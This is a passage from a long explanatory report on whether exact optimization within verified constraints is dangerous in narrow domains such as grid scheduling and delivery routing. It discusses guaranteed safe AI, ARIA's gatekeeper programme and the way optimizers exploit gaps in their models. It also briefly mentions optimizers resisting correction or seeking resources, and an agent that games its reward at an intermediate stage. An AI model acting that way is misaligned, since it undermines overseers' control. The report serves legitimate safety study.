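# Whether hard optimization within verified constraints is dangerous in narrow operational domains

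## What an exact solver does and what "verified" means

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best plan among those that satisfy a list of stated conditions. Airlines use it to match crews to flights, and grid operators use it to decide which power stations will run in which hours. Exact solvers do much of this work. They take a mathematical model of a problem and either find the best plan the model allows or prove how far their answer can be from the best. In this report, hard optimization means this kind of search for the single best plan under a stated objective, with no limit on how far the search pursues that objective.

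Some AI safety researchers think hard optimization is dangerous in almost any domain, because a strong enough optimizer will exploit whatever its model leaves out, even when every stated constraint provably holds. The opposing view is that in a narrow domain, such as crew rostering or warehouse operations, the model's omissions are limited and mostly familiar, staff correct them as they turn up, and a rostering program optimizes only the roster.

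"Dangerous" can mean two things in this dispute. One is ordinary operational failure, in which a plan breaks down and flights, power or medicines do not arrive. The other is an optimizer acting against human control, for instance by resisting correction or gathering resources that nobody meant it to have. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line between the permanent disempowerment of humanity and nearer harms such as disinformation and unfair automated decisions, and they think both call for much the same technical work. That may be true of the remedies, but evidence about one kind of danger doesn't easily carry over to the other. For example, a winter of cancelled flights shows very little about whether a solver would resist shutdown, and evidence that it would never resist does not rule out a plan that strands a hundred thousand passengers.

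### A paint plant with one mixer

A small example shows what a solver does. A paint plant has one mixer, which runs for 240 minutes a day, and 12 sacks of pigment. A batch of white paint takes 40 minutes and one sack, and earns £500. A batch of red takes 30 minutes and two sacks, and earns £400. The manager wants to make as much profit as possible in a day.

The manager chooses how many batches of white ($w$) and red ($r$) to make, and these two numbers are the decision variables. Profit is the objective, and the limits on mixer time and pigment are the constraints.

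$$\text{maximize } 500w + 400r \quad \text{subject to} \quad 40w + 30r \le 240, \quad w + 2r \le 12, \quad w, r \ge 0$$

The feasible set is all the plans that meet the constraints. Because the objective and the constraints only multiply the variables by fixed numbers and add the results, this is a linear program. On a graph, its feasible set is a four-sided figure. Profit rises steadily in one direction across it, so one of the corners always gives the maximum, and here there are only four to check. Making no paint earns £0, six batches of white earn £3,000, and six of red earn £2,400. The remaining corner, where mixer time and pigment both run out, is at 2.4 batches of white and 4.8 of red, and it earns £3,120. Industrial problems have far too many corners to list, so solvers use methods that skip nearly all of them.

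The £3,120 comes with a proof that anyone can check. Multiplying the mixer constraint by 12 and the pigment constraint by 20, then adding the two, gives exactly $500w + 400r$, the profit, on the left-hand side and $2{,}880 + 240 = 3{,}120$ on the right. So no plan that respects the constraints can earn more. Finding the multipliers takes some work, but checking them takes a minute.

A proof in this form is a certificate. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) explains that an algorithm producing a certificate returns enough extra data with its answer for a very simple program to confirm that the answer is right. People can verify this checking program by hand. Certificates are useful because whoever checks one does not have to trust, or even understand, the program that found it.

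### Branch and bound, and the optimality gap

The plant cannot make 2.4 batches. A problem in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program, and most scheduling problems are of this type because a crew either takes a flight or does not. Rounding the fractional solution is unreliable. Here it gives two batches of white and five of red, which is feasible and earns £3,000, but a better plan exists.

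The standard method for finding it is branch and bound. It starts from the fractional answer, which can't be carried out but gives an upper limit. Whole-number plans are a subset of all plans, so none of them can exceed £3,120. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, at most two batches of white and at least three, which together cover every whole-number plan. The linear program gives two white and five red (£3,000) in the first case and three white and four red (£3,100) in the second. Both answers are whole numbers, so no further splitting is needed, and £3,100 is the proved maximum.

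In a larger problem, most branches have fractional solutions, so the solver splits them again, which can go on for a very long time. Bounds keep this manageable by letting the solver drop a whole branch without searching it if the upper bound on the branch's profit is below the profit of a plan already found.

Suppose the manager had stopped the search after finding the £3,000 plan. The branch with three or more batches of white was still unexplored, so the ceiling was still £3,120. The difference, £120 or 4% of the plan's profit, is the proved optimality gap. No plan in the model can beat the one in hand by more than this, and the manager can be sure of that without knowing the best plan. (The true shortfall was £100.) Users of large models often stop once the gap is small.

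The winning plan uses 11 of the 12 sacks and all the available mixer time, $3 \times 40 + 4 \times 30 = 240$ minutes. The mixer constraint is therefore binding, while the sack constraint has a slack of one sack.

### What the proof covers

Someone has to wash the mixer when switching between white and red paint, which takes 20 minutes. The model omits this step, so the plan it treats as optimal actually takes 260 minutes, and the working day has only 240.

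The certificate is still correct, since it is a proof about two inequalities and the plan satisfies both. The problem was a model gap, a difference between the model and the real plant that affects the outcome, and checking the proof would not have uncovered it. With the wash in the model, the best plan is six batches of white and no red, for £3,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues built their framework, guaranteed safe AI, around this dependence on a model. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. In the paint plant,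 the world model consists of the batch times and sack counts, the specification is the pair of limits, and the verifier can be a person checking the arithmetic by hand. A verified constraint is therefore a condition that a plan provably satisfies relative to the world model, and the plan may not satisfy it in practice if that model is wrong.

The framework requires not only a correct proof but also a world model that covers every potential future effect relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. The plant's model does not meet this requirement. A cautious modeller might have set aside 20 minutes for washing every day, whether or not the plan used both colours. The best plan would then have been four white and two red, earning £2,800. That is £200 less than the best plan under an accurate model, but it would have fitted into the day. The proof cannot show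 that the model covers everything relevant, because a verifier can check the plan against the model but not the model against the plant.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They want world models that people can audit and that monitors can compare with incoming data while the system runs, because a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. Their reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough is that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. The second point seems right, but an explicit list includes only the assumptions somebody thought of, and the wash was missing because nobody had thought of it.

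They also give a simple calculation for the effect of model error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a policy proved safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a hundred steps, that probability is about 90%. For a hard optimizer, $\epsilon$ has to be the error rate along the plan it picks, which may be very different from the error rate across plans in general. The paint plant's feasible set contains 30 whole-number plans, counting the idle day, and the forgotten wash makes three of them overrun. A manager who picked a plan at random would overrun one time in ten, but the solver picks one of those three every time.

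### Hard and mild optimization

Mild optimization means deliberately stopping short of the best plan. *Mild optimization*, a page on the alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of a mild optimizer that is asked to paint one car pink. It paints one car and stops, and does not go on to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. One method is to rank the available plans by the objective and pick one at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named this quantilization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise between imitating people and maximizing outright.

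In the paint plant, the top tenth of the 30 plans consists of the optimum and the two plans that earn £3,000. Of those two, the all-white plan works, but the two-white, five-red plan needs 250 minutes once the wash is counted. A random pick from the top tenth therefore overruns two times in three, which is better than the optimum's certain failure but much worse than a blind pick from all 30. The result is still within the limit Taylor proved, that picking from the top tenth does on average at most ten times as much harm as picking blindly.

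Other ways of limiting optimization are weaker than they look. Taylor (2016), a research agenda that treats mild optimization as an open problem, counts early stopping as an ad hoc version of it, and a manager who accepts a 4% gap is doing something similar. But the best plan found by that point was the two-white, five-red plan, which also overruns. Stopping at a gap saves computing time, but the search has still pushed towards the top of the same flawed ranking. Accepting any plan that reaches a target, say £2,900, is usually called "satisficing". It does not help much either, because the most extreme plan also reaches the target, an objection Arbital raises.

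The main argument for giving up the best plan is a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Taylor quotes. When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. This follows from how optimization works, so it applies to scheduling a mixer as much as to a superintelligence. For example, spare minutes between batches add nothing to the objective, so the best plan has none.

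Other parts of the case depend on the optimizer's power and reach. MIRI gives the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, adds that some ways for a measure to diverge from what people want appear only under strong optimization, so good behaviour under weak optimization is poor evidence of good behaviour under strong optimization. It is less clear how much of this applies in a domain with one mixer and two kinds of paint.

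Verified constraints do not by themselves make the optimization mild. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a system must be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, because complete satisfaction relieves the pressure to optimize further. For example, a plan that takes 230 minutes fully satisfies a 240-minute limit, and shortening it would not satisfy the limit any better. But profit can always be higher, so a solver working within verified constraints still maximizes it to the last pound, right up against the limits that somebody wrote down.

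### The UK programme and its change of focus

The main public test of these ideas was meant to take place in operational domains. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and made David Dalrymple its director. In the founding thesis, first published in February 2024, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits it could verify. He wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, with electricity grid balancing and supply chain management among the candidates. His criteria favoured domains where the model gap ought to be small. They included solid scientific understanding, adequate measurements, outcomes that do not depend heavily on tiny differences in starting conditions, and an existing controller to compare against.

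Nine application teams had funding by April 2025. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of them, SAGEflex, which aimed to use many small learning controllers to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the British grid. According to the university, grid operators had not adopted this technique because it lacked safety guarantees.

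The programme then changed course. In November 2025 Dalrymple explained, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. His leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the machine-learning part of the programme as cancelled. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, moved the £18 million earmarked for that part to tools for modelling and proof, and wrote that "our initial focus is cybersecurity". Her list for later still includes energy and supply chains, with planning tools whose recommendations carry guarantees "relative to a formal model".

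The reasons for choosing cybersecurity are also relevant to the paint plant. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that attacks made purely by sending bits through wires have a bounded target, the behaviour of code on hardware, which engineers could in principle describe completely. They could not do this for a power grid, because its behaviour also depends on the weather and its customers. Even for software, *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. It sets aside £2–3 million for an independent team to spend one week in every eight trying to break what the other teams have proved.

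## Decades of exact optimization in industry, and what the record proves

ARIA has postponed its demonstrations in energy and supply chains, but companies in both fields have run optimizers every day for decades without anything like the guarantees Dalrymple wanted. People who think hard optimization is safe enough in narrow domains can cite this record, but what it proves depends on what the programs decide and what happens to a plan before anyone acts on it.

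### Scheduling power stations

PJM operates the electricity grid and wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. Each day it must decide which power stations will run in each hour of the next day, a problem known as unit commitment. Starting a station costs money, and many stations have to stay on for hours once started, so a decision about 6 a.m. limits the options at noon.

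PJM used to solve this problem by Lagrangian relaxation. The method adds a penalty for breaking the constraints that stations share, schedules each station separately under those penalties, and then adjusts the penalties until the schedules together meet the constraints. PJM's version often gave good schedules, but it could not measure how far they were from the best one. In August 2004 PJM switched to mixed-integer programming, which can measure that gap. *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) describes how other US grid operators followed.

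Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, two engineers from the software supplier and a PJM manager, describe a test problem that covered 593 generating units over 48 hours and had 615,792 constraints. An older version of the commercial solver CPLEX failed to get within 0.1% of the optimum in half an hour, and a newer version did so in 386 seconds. PJM found a gap of 0.1% acceptable for the day-ahead market, which in that test was about $260,000 on an objective worth $260 million. The companies that trade in the market review the results, and according to Streiffert and colleagues, a schedule even 1% from the optimum would not pass their review.

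PJM's operating manual (2025) sets out the daily timetable. Bids close at 11:00, and PJM publishes the schedule before 13:30. Owners of power stations can then revise their offers until 14:15, when PJM runs a second optimization to add stations if the updated forecast shows they are needed. On the day itself, a linear program runs every five minutes to set the output of the running stations about ten minutes ahead. A dispatcher enters several corrections to the demand forecast, the program computes a solution for each, and PJM sends instructions only after an operator approves one of the solutions.

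*Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing* (Josyula, 2019), a briefing from PJM's independent market monitor, shows how this approval step worked in practice. From January to May 2019 the program solved 242,076 cases, and operators approved about 26% of them. Every run produced at least three versions and operators normally needed only one, so they did not necessarily reject the rest. But they approved only 28 (about 1%) of the 2,341 cases that showed a shortage of reserves, the spare capacity a grid keeps ready for emergencies. Operators' judgement may explain some of that difference, and some may come from runs in which only the highest-demand version showed a shortage.

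MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, works on a similar daily cycle. It uses mixed-integer programming to decide when each of its power stations is on or off, according to INFORMS's *MISO*, a prize citation from the professional society for operations research. The market opened in April 2005, and MISO added reserves and similar services in January 2009. INFORMS puts the region's savings from 2007 to 2010 at between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion. That figure comes from MISO's own estimate of everything it does for the region, so only part of the savings is due to the solver.

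### Delivery routes at UPS

ORION, UPS's delivery routing program, decides the order in which a driver visits the day's customers, usually 140 to 160. It uses heuristics, which keep improving a route without proving how far it is from the best. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) explains that integer programming, an exact method, was too slow, because a van leaves as soon as staff have loaded it and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15 million a year. ORION is an example of heavy optimization on a very large scale, but it can't support any claim about proved optima.

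During the roughly four hours of loading each morning, ORION works out a new route for every van from scratch once a minute. Planners monitor and adjust the workloads. Drivers then carry out the routes, and Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS still encourages them to use their own judgement. UPS later announced that ORION covers more than 66,000 routes and recalculates them during the day.

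The first version failed. A team followed its routes in a car for several months and concluded that drivers could not use them. The order of stops changed from day to day and ignored how staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have lost time looking for packages. Deliveries to businesses came near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting from the same businesses. The map also had some customers in the wrong place. These were all gaps in the model, and UPS found them before the program had routed any working drivers.

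UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or shut it down. The team found that UPS, after a century of deliveries, had hardly any written rules about what makes a good route, so they built routes by hand to find out. Then they limited how far each stop could move from its usual place in the order and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. Deployment began with 21 drivers in 2008, and UPS expected to reach all 55,000 by the end of 2016. The system cost $295 million, and Holland and colleagues expected it to save between $300 million and $400 million a year. They also admit that it misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers still do better without it.

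### Airline crews and breakfast cereal

Airlines adopted optimization before UPS did. A crew-pairing program groups flights into trips of one or more days that start and end at a crew's home base. It searches an enormous number of possible trips for the cheapest set that covers every flight and respects the limits on working hours and rest. Airlines typically run it once for each monthly schedule. Planners check the result before crews bid for the trips, and controllers reassign crew members on the day if flights run late. Anbil, Gelman, Patty and Tanga reported in 1991 that better crew pairing was saving American Airlines more than $20 million a year.

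Brown, Keegan, Vigus and Wood (2001) described a large linear program that the cereal maker Kellogg had used for more than a decade. A weekly version helped staff decide which plant should make each product and where to ship it, and a monthly version helped managers set budgets and plan capacity. They estimated that the weekly version saved $4.5 million in 1995. People used the program's plans to make decisions, so the plans reached the factory floor more slowly than a dispatch instruction reaches a power station.

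### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that none of this has ever caused a catastrophe. Statisticians have a quick way to turn such a record into a limit on the risk, the rule of three. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

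If the failure rate $p$ were higher than $3/n$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials would be less than 5%, so $3/n$ is the upper 95% confidence bound on $p$.

PJM has scheduled its power stations by mixed-integer programming since August 2004, which makes about 8,100 daily runs by the end of November 2026. The bound is therefore 3 in 8,100, or one in 2,700, which at one run a day still allows a catastrophe about every seven years. Counting the five-minute dispatch runs instead gives the same yearly rate. At today's pace there would have been about 2.3 million of them, which would lower the bound to roughly one in 780,000 per run, but there are also 288 times as many runs in a year. The yearly bound depends on the 22 years of experience, not on the number of runs counted within them.

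Even this is too generous, because the runs are not independent. They use the same program and model, with the same omissions, and a mild Tuesday in May is nearly a repeat of the Monday before it. If PJM's model left out something that mattered only in the kind of severe cold spell that comes once in five years, the 22 years would contain about four real trials. The approximation is too rough for $n = 4$, but the exact formula gives a bound of 53%. A solver that failed in one out of five such cold spells would still have about a 40% chance of a clean record so far.

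The system has also changed. PJM's market grew from about 500 generating units to more than 1,100 within a few years, and the company has been replacing its software. Fernandez (2025), in *Next Generation Energy Markets Update*, reported that a new day-ahead engine had been running in parallel with the old one since June 2025, and that the two gave very consistent results. The old engine's record is some evidence about the new one, since both solve much the same model, but a new program can have new defects, and PJM was still correcting some in September 2025.

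These accounts are also a selected sample. Most come from the people who built the systems, and several come from prize competitions. A company that abandons an optimizer is unlikely to publish a paper about it, and UPS might not have described its first failure if its second attempt had also failed.

The record is free of catastrophes only if "catastrophe" means something very large. Airline schedules have collapsed for days, and blackouts have hit millions of people on grids that use these solvers. Whether the optimization was to blame varies from case to case, but nobody can cite the record as evidence that these systems avoid ordinary operational failures.

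### What else could have kept the record clean

In all of these cases, people review the solver's output before it is used. In the UPS test, the early routes scored well in the program, but everyone who tried to drive them thought they were bad. Power markets also need human review. Gisin, Gu and David (2017) reported in *Factors Impacting Large-scale Security Constrained Unit Commitment Performance*, presented at a conference at the US energy regulator, that day-ahead results took two to three hours to post and often needed several reruns. So part of the solver's apparent record is due to the staff who reran it. However, a dispatcher who must approve a plan every few minutes has time to spot a shortage of reserves but not to consider what the model leaves out.

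The models are also narrow, even when they are large. PJM's 600,000 constraints describe the same few kinds of thing, such as the output of a power station or the flow on a line. A route in ORION is an order of stops for one driver. Most of the plans also take effect slowly enough for someone to change them. PJM publishes its schedule around midday for a day that starts at midnight, with another optimization in between. A bad route at UPS usually disrupts one van for one day.

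Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general explanation. It describes companies as optimizing on two levels. The inner level uses fast methods such as linear programming to pursue a measurable target, which may be the wrong one. The outer level is a slow test of solvency, since a company that keeps losing money eventually goes bankrupt even if it meets its internal targets. This test is a very poor source of feedback, because it gives a single bit of information, solvent or bankrupt, about millions or billions of decisions, and a big retailer like Sears can take decades to fail. But it does measure what matters for the company's survival, so it limits how far an inner optimizer with the wrong target can drift.

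This fits UPS fairly well. The company compared routes with what drivers could do, and required each delivery centre to show better results for at least two weeks before the deployment team moved on. A finance group with no stake in ORION checked the savings. These tests are quicker and more informative than bankruptcy, though UPS presumably ran them because it risked losing money.

The account fits a grid operator less well and has to rely more on audits there, because no competitor is waiting to take over PJM's power lines. The *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes Monitoring Analytics, the firm that produced it, as independent of PJM's management, its board and the companies that trade in its market. The federal energy regulator requires this monitoring and can enforce its rules. Josyula's count of approved dispatch cases came from the same work.

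This kind of correction requires failures and people who survive to learn from them. Gwern adds that companies copy one another's good practices badly, so even the lessons of a bankruptcy spread slowly. That may be good enough for late parcels and overpriced electricity, but it offers little protection against a first failure too large to recover from. A long run of small, corrected mistakes also provides little evidence about how likely such a failure is.

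### Search pressure that is already at its maximum

The best argument from the industrial record rests on proofs of optimality, not on the number of runs. When a solver proves that a plan is optimal, no other optimizer, however intelligent, can find a better one in the same model. Given the paint plant's model and objective, a superintelligence would also choose three batches of white and four of red.

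*Embedded Agency* warns that some problems appear only under strong optimization. An exact solver that closes the optimality gap has found the best plan its model allows, and more computing power would only produce the same plan sooner. Any harm that comes from maximizing that objective in that model is therefore harm people could already have seen.

PJM's switch in 2004 was close to a test of this. The new method could prove how near its schedules were to the optimum. On one day-ahead problem, the old and new methods came within a few hundredths of a per cent of each other, with similar numbers of stations running. On a harder reliability problem, the old method got stuck and the new one found a schedule about 16% cheaper, though Streiffert and colleagues call that difference unusual. PJM's schedules had mostly been near the model's optimum already, and closing the remaining gap did not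 suddenly change the kind of schedule it got.

Solvers usually stop slightly short of the optimum, and *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) notes that specialists call any plan within the chosen gap "optimal". A gap of 0.1% leaves a stronger optimizer almost nothing to gain on the objective, but its plan might still be quite different. The paint plant's two £3,000 plans, for example, score the same, but only one fits into the day. Plans with nearly equal scores can have very different consequences outside the model, so the argument is only approximate unless the gap is zero. The argument does not cover ORION, because nobody knows how far its routes are from the best ones.

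A bigger limitation is that the argument holds only for a fixed model, and companies don't keep their models fixed. Gisin and colleagues reported that grid operators wanted faster solvers partly to add many more features. PJM wanted a more flexible method to represent transmission limits and some types of gas plant more accurately. After optimizing the order of stops, UPS began optimizing which van carries which package. Better solvers therefore tend to lead to larger models, in which the program makes more decisions. Each enlargement may close some gaps and open others, and companies can't tell which from experience with the smaller model. A general AI system that wrote the optimization model as well as solving it would take this much further.

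### What follows for each kind of danger

For ordinary operational failure, the record supports the view that companies can optimize very hard in these domains for years and gain far more than they lose, provided that people test the plans and can change them. The evidence is good for common conditions but poor for rare ones. It also comes from solvers whose output people reviewed, so it does not justify removing the reviewers. If an operator began sending out dispatch instructions without approval, the previous 22 years would not be evidence that the new practice was safe.

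None of the published accounts describes a solver that acted against human control, whether by resisting correction or by trying to acquire resources outside its task. This record is reassuring about these programs, especially where they already solve their models to proved optimality, because a faster computer would not make them behave differently. The record is much less informative about other kinds of AI. People who worry about power-seeking mostly expect it from systems that can reason about their operators and the wider world. They would have predicted a clean record for a program that schedules power stations, as would people who think the worry is mistaken, so the record gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

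## How an exact optimum presses on errors in its model

Experience with optimizers is a poor guide to rare conditions. Geometry can partly make up for this, because it shows where in the feasible set an exact solver's plan will be and how much a model error matters there.

### Why the best plan is in a corner

The best fractional plan for the paint plant was at a corner, where mixer time and pigment ran out together. Larger linear programs work the same way. In a problem with $n$ variables, a corner is a feasible plan at which at least $n$ independent constraints bind. If the feasible set has corners and a best plan exists, then at least one corner is a best plan. To see why, suppose fewer than $n$ independent constraints bind at a feasible plan. The planner can then shift the plan slightly in either direction along some line without violating any constraint. Profit changes at a constant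 rate along that line, so the planner can move the plan one way or the other, without losing money, until another constraint binds. Repeating this leads to a corner.

A binding constraint has no slack, so any error in it affects the plan in full. The fractional plan uses exactly 240 minutes, and if a batch of white takes 41 minutes instead of 40, the day overruns by 2.4 minutes. Slack in a constraint absorbs small errors in it. The whole-number plan of three white and four red leaves one sack unused, so it would still work if a batch of red needed 2.2 sacks instead of two. *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, from the documentation of the commercial solver Gurobi, illustrates the contrast with drawings. Moving one constraint enlarges the feasible set but leaves the best plan unchanged, while tilting another changes the best plan.

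Real problems are often a little less exposed to model errors than this. Many of the constraints that bind at a corner only stop a quantity from going below zero, and that limit can't be wrong. Whole-number plans also tend to miss the corners, as the paint plant's did, which leaves some unplanned slack.

### Ten binding constraints and a safety margin

Suppose that $k$ of the binding constraints contain uncertain numbers, and that the error in each is independent of the others and equally likely to help or hurt. Each constraint then holds in reality with probability one half, and all of them hold with probability

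$$P(\text{all } k \text{ hold}) = 2^{-k}$$

For two constraints this is 25%. For ten it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%, even though the solver has proved that the plan satisfies all ten in the model.

This result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a single cause moves them all together, as when an approximate power-flow model is wrong in the same direction on every line, the constraints hold or fail together and the probability can be as high as one half. The calculation also ignores the size of the failure, and a mixer that runs a minute late may not matter.

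A safety margin changes the result quickly. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, and the planner tightens each constraint by a fixed number of standard deviations before solving. The solver still pushes the plan right up to the tightened limit, but that limit is some way inside the real one.

| Margin, in standard deviations | One constraint holds | All ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
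| 1 | 84% | 18% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 79% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 98.7% |

Robust optimization is the systematic version of this. The planner states a range for each uncertain number, and the solver finds the best plan that satisfies every constraint for all values in those ranges. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski work through a small case in *Robust linear Optimization*, their chapter in the manual of the solver MOSEK. A company can buy two raw materials that contain an active agent and make two drugs from them. The best plan is to buy 439 kg of the second material and make 17,552 packs of the first drug, for a profit of $8,820. The model has four variables, and four constraints bind: the budget, the balance between the agent bought and the agent used, and the lower limits of zero on the unused material and the drug not made.

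The agent content of the second material varies by 2% in either direction, so half the time the company has too little agent. It then makes 2% fewer packs but loses more than a fifth of its profit, because it has already paid for the material. On average it earns about $7,850. When the model includes the variation, the solver switches to the first material, whose content varies by only 0.5%, and the company is guaranteed to earn $8,295.

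The solver originally chose the agent in the second material because it was 0.05% cheaper. This choice brought four times as much variability, but the model did not include variability, so the small saving decided the result.

### The NETLIB study

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined how common this fragility is in 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems that includes many real applications. They had to guess which numbers were uncertain, and they explain in *Robust optimization* (2002) that they did so largely by appearance. A coefficient like 8.598819 probably describes a machine or a forecast, and hardly anyone could know it to seven digits. A coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem. They assumed that coefficients in equality constraints, and any that could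 be written as a fraction with a denominator of up to 100, were exact, and they treated the rest as uncertain. Then they took the optimal plan from CPLEX and changed the uncertain coefficients at random by as little as 0.01%.

In 13 of the 90 problems, the optimal plan now broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side, the number the constraint compares the plan with. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) add that the violation exceeded 100% in six of the 13 and reached 210,000% in the worst case, a problem named PILOT4.

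Another constraint in PILOT4 shows how such a tiny change can do so much damage. At the optimal plan, its left-hand side is about 104,958 minus seven quantities that total about 104,935. The difference must be at least 23.4, and the plan meets that minimum exactly, to within the precision of the computer. An error of 0.1% in the seven coefficients can shift the total of the seven quantities by 105, more than four times the required difference. When Ben-Tal and colleagues applied random errors of up to 0.1%, the constraint failed half the time, as expected from the coin-toss argument, and the shortfalls averaged 125% of the requirement.

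These percentages somewhat exaggerate the failures. A shortfall of 105 is large compared with 23.4 but is only 0.1% of the quantities involved, and whether it matters depends on what the constraint represents. In 77 of the problems, no constraint failed by more than 50%. Still, 13 unusable plans out of 90 is a lot for errors of one part in ten thousand, and few companies know their data that precisely.

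For every NETLIB problem, a plan that tolerated errors of 0.1% was less than 1% worse on the objective than the fragile optimum. A planner could therefore remove most of the fragility in these problems without giving up hard optimization, by optimizing just as hard over a model that included the uncertainty in its numbers. The guarantee covers only errors within the stated ranges, and only in numbers that somebody thought to treat as uncertain.

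### Small errors in the objective

An error in the objective doesn't change the feasible set, but it can move the solver's answer to a different corner. In the paint plant, for example, the best fractional plan changes to six batches of white and no red if red earns less than £375 a batch rather than the £400 in the model. If red earns £370, the old plan makes £2,976 and the new one £3,000, so the manager loses only £24 by keeping the old plan.

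The loss can be larger. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can wait in a common state, move to an intermediate stage, and go on from there to a final goal with a very large reward. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time back in the common state. The feasible set is every way the agent could divide its time between the states, and the objective is its average reward. If the designer's reward function gives even a small credit for the intermediate stage, then at the best corner of this set, the agent stays at that stage and never reaches the goal. This is because it collects the credit at every step, but could collect the large reward only rarely.

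Something similar happened in PILOT4, where a small relative error acted on a very large quantity. Hard optimization makes such combinations more likely because a solver expands activities whose modeled value is too high. The best-scoring plan therefore tends to have a score that is too high, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse.

### What the objective leaves out

An optimized design can fail even when every number in its model is correct, because the model leaves something out. In their 2002 survey, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a bracket of thin bars, with a fixed total weight, to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. A different load one hundredth as strong produced 17 times as much compliance, the measure of how far a structure gives way. The model counted only stiffness under the main load, so the best design had very little stiffness against others. A bracket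 that also resisted small stray loads was only 0.24% more compliant under the main one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how far this effect can go. In their model, people value $L$ attributes of the world, $s_1, \dots, s_L$, and more of each is better. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ represents limited resources, and raising any attribute uses some of them up. Each attribute also has a floor $b_i$. The optimizer, which they call a robot, gets an objective $\tilde{U}$ that mentions only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$:

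$$\text{maximize } \tilde{U}(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0, \quad s_i \ge b_i \text{ for all } i$$

Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. This would raise the objective's value, so the state could not have been the best one.

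They illustrate the model with a service that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the squared scores to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with scores of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective because the other two are hard to measure. As the optimizer raises both scores together, the total value climbs to 20, with all four scores at 5, and then falls. If scores cannot go below zero, the optimizer stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, although the objective has risen from 2 to 14.1.

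Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that reaching a floor need not be a disaster. In the example, the floor of zero limits the damage. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must have a floor so low that the loss outweighs all gains elsewhere.

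For narrow domains, the most doubtful assumption is that the optimizer can change every attribute people care about. A crew-rostering program can cut rest periods and spare time, but it has no decision variable for engine safety or ticket prices. The same paper also shows that if the unmentioned attributes stay fixed, and the objective weighs the others as people would, every gain in the objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think a designer would have to keep those attributes fixed, and they expect this to be difficult because the list is long and partly unknown. In a narrow domain, much of the list stays fixed automatically because the plan cannot affect it. The remaining danger comes from things people value that the plan can change but the model omits. UPS reduced this danger by limiting how far ORION could move a stop from its usual place, which protected qualities of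 a good route that nobody had written down.

They also prove that people can keep gaining from an incomplete objective if they revise it often enough. The optimizer must not waste resources and must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions, and each new objective must cover the attributes that matter most at that point. A company that reviews a plan every month comes much closer to meeting these conditions than one that sets an objective only once.

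### When Goodhart's law is benign and when it is severe

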